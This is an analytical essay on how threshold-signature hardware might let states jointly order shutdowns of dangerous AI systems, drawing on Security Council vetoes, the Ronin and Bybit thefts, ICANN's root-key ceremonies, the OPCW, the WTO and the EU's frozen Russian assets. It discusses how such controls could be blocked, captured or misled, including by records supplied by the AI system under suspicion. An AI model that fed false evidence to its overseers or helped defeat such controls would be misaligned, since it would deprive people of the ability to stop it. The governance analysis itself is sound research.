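A powerful state that cannot persuade others to join its bloc may be able to buy their votes or threaten them. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) looked for signs of this among the states that rotate through ten of the Council's fifteen seats on two-year terms. It found that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while the country held one of those seats, and rose more in years when the Council had important decisions to make.

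Higher aid does not prove that anyone changed a vote, but some governments have been openly punished for their votes. In November 1990 Yemen voted against authorising war with Iraq. An American diplomat told its ambassador that this would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and the United States soon cancelled about $70 million in aid to Yemen.

An AI enforcement key would be worth far more than one vote on a resolution. In the hypothetical council, five states supported the text on AI in nuclear command and six abstained. If the threshold were eight and those five wanted to order a shutdown, they would need three of the six abstainers to sign. A large state could block the shutdown by keeping just four of the six from signing.

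Its task would also be easier if machines run by default, because a key-holder could then refuse to stop them by doing nothing. A frightened government could say that it was still studying the evidence, and nobody could prove that it had given in.

Hiding who signed might protect small states from revenge. A chip that counts ordinary signatures has to identify each signer, but with many threshold signature schemes the finished signature is the same whichever key-holders produced it, so outsiders cannot tell who took part. The other signers may still know, and a powerful state can demand to watch a small one sign. Secrecy would also keep citizens from learning whether their own government had helped to shut down a neighbour's hospitals.

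### One company with five keys

Existing shared-key systems have failed in ways that would not show up in a voting record. The best-known case is Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Players deposited cryptocurrency in a shared store, and releasing it required signatures from five of nine key-holders, called validators.

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game Axie Infinity, ran four of the nine validators on the game's Ronin bridge, where withdrawals needed five signatures. In November 2021 it was struggling to serve a surge of new users, so the Axie DAO, an organisation of people involved in the game, allowed it to sign on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission. In March 2022 attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis took its four keys and used the permission to get a fifth signature. They stole about $620 million, and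 the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Sky Mavis did not notice for six days, until a user reported being unable to withdraw money.

On paper, one company held four of the system's keys, so five was the only threshold that would stop it from either seizing control or blocking action on its own. Once the company could also use the DAO's key, no threshold could prevent both, although the number of keys and the threshold had not changed.

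Sky Mavis afterwards raised the threshold from five to eight of the nine validators. This made theft harder, but it also let any two validators stop withdrawals. A threshold that high suits a store of money, where doing nothing is safe, but not an order to shut down a dangerous AI system.

States could lose independent control of their keys through routine arrangements. A small country might ask an ally to host its signing equipment, or let the ally sign for it during a crisis and forget to withdraw the permission. The chips would still count two valid signatures, even though one state controlled both. An enforcement treaty could make every delegation expire automatically and require members to declare who operates their equipment, although a secret arrangement would be hard to detect.

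### One false display

The signers at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, were separate people with separate keys, and nobody stole the keys. On 21 February 2025 several of them, including the chief executive, approved what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own accounts, but the order they signed gave attackers control of the sending account. The attackers took about $1.5 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft until then, and the FBI again blamed North Korea.

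Bybit's signers all relied on a web page supplied by another company, Safe. Attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page so that it showed the signers a harmless transaction. The devices that held the keys could have revealed the difference, but they displayed the real transaction in a form that was hard to check. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because the additional signers would have looked at the same false page.

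Key-holders in an AI enforcement system could avoid the simplest version of this attack. Each state could build its own signing device, decode the order on it and check that a supposed three-day pause was not a permanent shutdown. Separate evidence about whether the order is justified would be harder to get. Fifteen governments might all depend on the same laboratory's tests or the same company's logs, and some of the records could come from the AI system under suspicion. An error in these shared sources could lead all fifteen to sign an unjustified order or refuse a justified one.

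### The keys to the internet's root zone

The root zone is the top level of the internet's address book, which computers use to find websites. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, protects the root zone with a signing key so that computers can detect forged entries. ICANN keeps copies of the key in secure machines at two sites, in California and Virginia.

Fourteen volunteers from different countries, seven for each site, help control the machines. Each holds a physical key to a safe-deposit box containing smart cards needed to operate the machines. At least three of a site's seven volunteers normally have to take part. Seven other volunteers hold cards for recovering the cryptographic key from a backup if the machines fail, and five of them are needed to do so.

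The boxes, the machines and the buildings are all in the United States, so control is less international than the volunteers' nationalities suggest. Volunteers meeting in Brazil could not sign anything. The arrangement protects well against a dishonest employee, because several people have to cooperate while others watch. It protects far less well against the US government, which could close both sites or stop volunteers from entering. An enforcement system with keys in fifteen capitals would have the same weakness if one country hosted all the equipment that issued the orders.

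Low thresholds have helped the system cope with ordinary absences. If each volunteer were independently available 80% of the time, at least three of seven would be available 99.5% of the time, compared with 85% for at least five. But some failures affect all the volunteers at once. In February 2020 a signing ceremony was several days late because a safe would not open and a locksmith had to drill through the lock.

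Two months later the COVID-19 pandemic kept nearly all the volunteers at home. Several mailed their keys to ICANN, whose staff opened the boxes while the volunteers watched by video. The staff also prepared nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, in case nobody could travel later in the year.

This kept the address book working, but for one ceremony the organisation also held the keys of the volunteers who were supposed to check it. It then needed no further consent from them for nine months. Nobody was likely to object, because the task was routine and technical and the group was cooperative. Rival states with the same problem would have to either let the system stop or send their keys to Washington or Beijing.

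## Blockage and abuse in existing international bodies

Shared-key systems in use today protect money and internet addresses, and no state has used one to coerce another. The closest evidence on coercion comes from bodies where states vote on sanctions, investigations and binding rulings. States often block decisions in these bodies. Clear cases of a majority abusing its power are much rarer, but states seldom give a body strong powers unless they can block its decisions, so majorities have had few chances to abuse such powers.

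### Vetoes in the Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that every member state must apply. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (Sievers and Daws, 2026) lists 320 vetoes on 265 proposals as of 7 April 2026.

| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Vetoes since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
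| Soviet Union, later Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

Russia and China have each cast at least one more veto since then, against the panel monitoring sanctions on Iran. Sixty of the 320 vetoes kept countries out of the UN, and the other 260 concerned peace and security.

Vetoes have become more frequent. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), permanent members vetoed 30 drafts in the 25 years to 2014 and 37 in the ten years after that, about three times as many per year. China cast all 15 of its vetoes between 2007 and 2025 together with Russia, so those drafts would have failed even without China's veto.

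The count also misses many blocked actions, because members often drop or weaken a draft when they expect a veto, usually without a written record. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan as places where the threat of a veto prevented meaningful action against atrocities.

But some vetoes may have done good. The permanent members wanted the veto partly so that the Council could not take coercive action against one of them and start a larger war. Nobody knows how many wars this prevented, if any. The figures measure how often one or two powers blocked a measure that otherwise had enough votes, but not whether the measure would have worked.

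### Chemical attacks in Syria

Russia vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria after the civil war began in 2011, and China joined it on ten of them. Several concerned chemical weapons. In August 2015 the Council, including Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, voted unanimously to set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was using these weapons. By late 2016 it had blamed government forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one attack with mustard gas. When other members proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them.

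In April 2017, sarin killed more than eighty people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism was investigating who was responsible, under a mandate due to end that November. Russia vetoed the mandate's renewal on 24 October, two days before the team blamed the Syrian government for the attack. It vetoed another renewal on 16 November and a thirty-day extension the next day. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town and had relied on weak evidence. Russia had agreed to the team's creation in 2015, but the mandate expired unless the Security Council renewed it, and Russia could veto each renewal, so the team shut down.

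The team's supporters took the question to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member can veto its ordinary decisions. If consensus fails, the conference of all members decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting yes or no. On 27 June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria.

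Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the OPCW could not acquire this power without an amendment to the convention. A single vote against defeats an amendment, while blocking an ordinary decision takes a third of the votes, so Russia could block the change alone only if it counted as an amendment.

In November 2018 Russia and China proposed a group of experts to review the new power to assign blame, and lost by 82 votes to 30. They also opposed the budget that paid for the investigators, but it passed by 99 to 27. In April 2020 the investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's council gave Syria ninety days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and related facilities. Syria didn't, and in April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria and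 Russia called the findings fabricated and the vote political.

Russia and Syria both stayed in the OPCW. Russia kept voting against budgets that paid for the investigators, and it remained a member after losing its seat on the Executive Council in 2023. Syria's new government began cooperating with inspectors after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

Syria and Russia risked little by staying in the OPCW, because it could do little to either of them. Syria lost its votes but was still bound by its obligations, and any serious punishment would have had to come from the Security Council, where Russia could veto it. The blockade did more harm, because it left a gap of nearly two and a half years between the last veto on the first team and the second team's first findings, although a commission of the UN Human Rights Council blamed the Syrian government for some chlorine attacks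 in the meantime.

Both majorities were also less than half of the OPCW's 193 members. If each member had held a key, the 82 votes of 2018 and the 87 of 2021 would have fallen short of the 97 needed for a simple majority.

### The World Trade Organization's empty court

The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, was in effect a 3-of-7 system whose keys expired. Three of its seven members heard each case, and members served four-year terms.

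Appointing a member to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body takes consensus, so any WTO country can block an appointment. The United States began blocking all appointments in 2017, and seats emptied as terms ended. On 10 December 2019 two of the last three members finished their terms, which left too few to hear a new appeal. The last member left in November 2020.

The seats on the WTO's Appellate Body are still empty. In late September 2026, the US blocked a proposal to start filling them. It was the hundredth time the US had done so, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. Of the WTO's 166 members, 130 support the proposal. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) describes the October talks on reforming the WTO as full of ideas but unlikely to lead to agreement.

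The WTO's Appellate Body has no members to hear appeals, so a losing country can stall a ruling by appealing it, as the US has done. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* reports that the US appealed a ruling on tax credits around the time it blocked the 95th proposal to fill the vacancies.

Successive US governments have accused the WTO's Appellate Body of abusing its power by inventing obligations that members never accepted. The US could do little about individual rulings, since only a consensus of all members could reject them. So it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, where it did have a veto. In September 2025 it told members that it would advance its interests while preserving its sovereignty, as Kanth (2025) reports in *WTO: US blocks Appellate Body appointments*.

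An enforcement system could fail in the same way if its keys needed replacing. Suppose ordering a shutdown takes eight of fifteen keys. Each key lasts four years, the expiry dates are evenly spaced, and replacing a key requires unanimous consent. If one state refused every replacement, only seven valid keys would remain after just over two years, too few to order a shutdown. That state would have blocked shutdowns without changing the 8-of-15 rule or voting against one. Replacing a key should therefore take no more votes than ordering a shutdown, or the old key should stay valid until it is replaced.

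In 2020, some WTO members, including the EU and China, agreed to send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators as a partial substitute. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* mentions members urging others to join. The US has not joined, so the arrangement does not help members in disputes with the US. Some lawyers argued that members could fill the empty Appellate Body seats by majority vote in the WTO's General Council. Members never tried this, probably because they feared the US would leave.

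### Russia's frozen reserves

The European Union froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. The assets are worth about €210 billion, and most are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks. Under the EU's sanctions rules, all 27 governments had to agree to renew the freeze every six months, so Russia could have taken its money back if one government refused.

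The unanimity rule worked better than one might expect. The EU has had economic sanctions on Russia since 2014, and by late 2025 its members had renewed them about twenty times without a failure. If each of the 27 governments had an independent 1% chance of refusing each time, about a quarter of renewals would have failed, and the chance of twenty successes in a row would have been less than 1 in 200. Governments evidently refused less often than that or accepted something in return for their votes. In March 2025, for example, the EU removed a few people from its sanctions lists after Hungary threatened to block a renewal.

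By December 2025 a failed renewal had become much more dangerous. The EU was considering a loan to Ukraine that relied on the frozen assets, and an early American peace plan would have put some of them into US-run projects. On 12 December the EU's governments adopted a separate ban on transferring the assets, under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger 2025) explains that this emergency article allows "measures appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority, the EU's double majority of states and population.

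The new legal basis lowered the threshold for the freeze and reversed its default.

| | Ordinary sanctions | Ban of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| If governments decide nothing | The freeze ends | The freeze continues |
| To keep the freeze | All 27 must agree every six months | No vote is needed |
| To end the freeze | One government refuses to renew | The European Commission proposes it and a qualified majority agrees |

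Hungary could previously have ended the freeze alone, but now it can't even start the process. The Commission, the EU's executive, can keep the assets frozen by not proposing to end the freeze. If it does propose this, a group of governments large enough to block a qualified majority can stop the proposal. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the assets would stay frozen even if the EU let all its other economic sanctions on Russia lapse.

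The ban is officially temporary. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) sets three conditions for ending it: Russia must stop the war, pay Ukraine enough in reparations to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy. Kreilinger says the freeze could last indefinitely.

The ban's legal basis depends on treating the freeze as economic policy. The EU argues in the regulation that Russia would spend the money on the war and on sabotage in Europe, which would harm the EU's economy. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the measure is still mainly foreign policy, so the EU had no power to adopt it under that article. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the ban unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy.

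Kreilinger also warned that governments that had opposed the manoeuvre might retaliate by vetoing other decisions that still needed unanimity. A court might annul the ban, which would damage the EU's credibility. The European Parliament had no say in it.

So far the consequences have mostly been lawsuits. A Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and in June 2026 Euroclear sued the Russian central bank in Belgium to block the ruling (The Moscow Times, *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court*, 2026). The central bank has challenged the transfer ban in the EU's courts. In October the court allowed twelve member states and the Commission to take part in the case, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reports. The Commission's first yearly review of the ban is due by 31 December.

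Hungary lost a related case in September 2026, over a 2024 decision to spend profits from the frozen assets on Ukraine's defence. The court said it had no jurisdiction because the decision was closely tied to foreign and security policy (Ancsy, 2026, *Elutasította a befagyasztott orosz vagyon felhasználását célzó uniós kezdeményezést támadó magyar keresetet*). The EU adopted the transfer ban as an economic measure, so it will be harder to defend the ban by arguing that the court lacks jurisdiction. Removing one government's veto may have given the courts more power over the result.

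Belgium had more to lose than Hungary. If the EU had lent the frozen Russian money to Ukraine and later had to return it, Russia's first target would have been Euroclear, the Belgian company that held most of it. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Article 122 would also allow this loan by qualified majority. But Belgium, which would have borne most of the risk, objected, and the EU's leaders chose not to outvote it. A week after the ban, they agreed that the EU would borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead.

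### Which bodies can outvote their members

Voting rules tend to vary with the kind of organisation. NATO and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations decide by consensus. Most UN agencies can decide by simple or two-thirds majority, with one vote per state. Weighted voting is most common in bodies that handle money, such as the World Bank.

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) survey the main voting systems and find all of them unsatisfactory in some way. They blame the selfishness of great powers less than the difficulty of finding a rule that lets a group decide efficiently and also protects its members' legitimate interests. In *Balancing Design Objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) treat the choice of rule as a compromise between three aims of an organisation's founders: controlling what it does, getting others to join and comply, and keeping it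 able to act when circumstances change.

As Buchanan and Tullock's theory would predict, states accept majority rule where losing a vote does them little harm, and elsewhere they demand a veto or stay out. The Security Council has the strongest powers of any international body, and its founding conference nearly failed over the veto. Security Council Report recounts that US Senator Tom Connally told the delegates in 1945 that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have torn up the UN Charter, and then tore up his own copy. If founders choose rules this way, counting failures under unanimity and under majority voting is not enough to compare the two.

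The 82 states that outvoted Russia at the OPCW gained the power to publish a finding, so their conduct is poor evidence of how they would behave if they could switch off Russia's data centres. The EU's restraint towards Belgium is also poor evidence, because EU members deal with one another on hundreds of other questions and expect to need Belgium's vote again.

In a few cases, a majority has imposed a heavy burden on states that voted against it. In September 2015, EU governments voted by qualified majority to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against, and Hungary then refused to take anyone. Under this scheme and a smaller one, governments moved only about 35,000 of a planned 160,000 people. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland had broken the law, but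 by then the schemes had been over for more than two years.

The EU outvoted Hungary on the frozen assets much more successfully than it outvoted governments on the asylum scheme, because Hungary did not have to do anything. The money was in Belgium, which supported the ban. The asylum scheme needed the outvoted governments to open reception centres and process applications.

Other outvoted states have left. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions. Its treaty let members exempt themselves by objecting, and Norway still hunts whales under its objection. Japan gave up its objection under American pressure but left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. In April 2022 the UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, and Russia announced the same day that it was leaving.

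Neither country lost much by leaving. Hungary would have lost a great deal by leaving the EU, so it stayed and disobeyed. Under an AI enforcement system, a state could be unable to leave or disobey, at least until it could make its own chips.

Blockades are therefore the more common failure on record, and in Syria they were also the more harmful one. But they would look relatively less bad in a body with real power over its members. Some blockades are also reactions to majority decisions, or to the fear of them. The US closed the Appellate Body because it objected to rulings it could not veto, and Russia tried to cut the OPCW's budget after losing the 2018 vote.

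### From votes to signatures

States can ignore voting rules that nobody enforces. The UN Charter bars a Security Council member from voting on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party. Security Council Report cites eight cases between 1946 and 1951 in which members obeyed this rule, and sixteen between 1952 and 1990 in which they did not. Since 1960 members have hardly ever abstained for this reason. Russia vetoed resolutions about its own invasion of Ukraine.

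Chips could enforce such a rule automatically. If an order applied only to data centres in one country, the chips could ignore that country's key and count the other fourteen. But the rule would have to be defined exactly. Lawyers still disagree about what a "dispute" is and who is a party to one, and the same questions would arise if an order covered several countries or all of them.

Exact rules also prevent the kind of reinterpretation that saved the investigation in Syria and the freeze on Russia's assets. In both cases, a majority facing a veto described its proposal in different legal terms and adopted it under a lower threshold. Suppose that computers at Euroclear had controlled the assets and would release them unless they received 27 valid signatures every six months. If Hungary had refused to sign, the computers would have released the assets, whatever the other 26 states argued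 about Article 122. The same rule would have preserved the veto Hungary had been promised.

Hardware enforcement would therefore make both failures worse than in these records. A blockade would last longer because the majority could not work around it, and a seizure would do more damage because outvoted states could not ignore it as Hungary ignored the asylum scheme. Evidence that states can tolerate a voting rule in a treaty doesn't show that they could tolerate the same rule enforced by a chip.

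If a bloc refuses to sign a shutdown order, the other governments can usually still turn off the data centres on their own territory by cutting the power. The refusal would then matter mainly for machines in the countries that refused to sign. The other governments have no such workaround when keys are needed to restart a locked chip or decrypt a model.

Designers could also give the system a second route for decisions from the start. The UN has a weak one. When a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can take up the question, and since 2022 it has had to meet within ten working days of almost every veto. It debated the veto on the Iran panel on 1 October 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). But the Assembly can only recommend action, so the panel remained closed.

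A stronger version would let any twelve of the Council's fifteen members override a veto. Five real votes show what this would have changed.

| Vetoed draft | Votes in favour | Would twelve votes have overridden the veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing the Syria investigation, 24 October 2017 | 11 | No |
| Renewing it, 16 November 2017 | 11 | No |
| Extending it for thirty days, 17 November 2017 | 12 | Yes |
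| Ceasefire in Gaza, 18 September 2025 | 14 | Yes |
| Extending the Iran sanctions panel, 17 September 2026 | 11 | No |

The twelve-vote override would have kept the Syria investigation open for another month. It would also have defeated the United States on Gaza, where the United States cast the only vote against the draft, and that alone would probably lead Washington to reject the idea. On Iran, Russia and China would still have kept the panel closed because Somalia and Pakistan abstained (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). Under a twelve-vote override, a power that wanted to block an order would need three other states to withhold their signatures, but none of them would have to vote no.
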